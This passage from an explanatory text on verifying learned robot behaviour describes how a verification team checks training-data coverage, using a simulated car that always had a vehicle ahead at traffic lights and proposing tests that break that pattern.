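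They also ask whether the training data are balanced and cover the whole range of conditions in which the robot will operate. For the car at the traffic lights, the developers would have to record that there was a vehicle in front of the car at every simulated light, and that this vehicle almost never ran a red light. The verification team could then test the car behind a vehicle that runs a red light, and at a light with no vehicle ahead.
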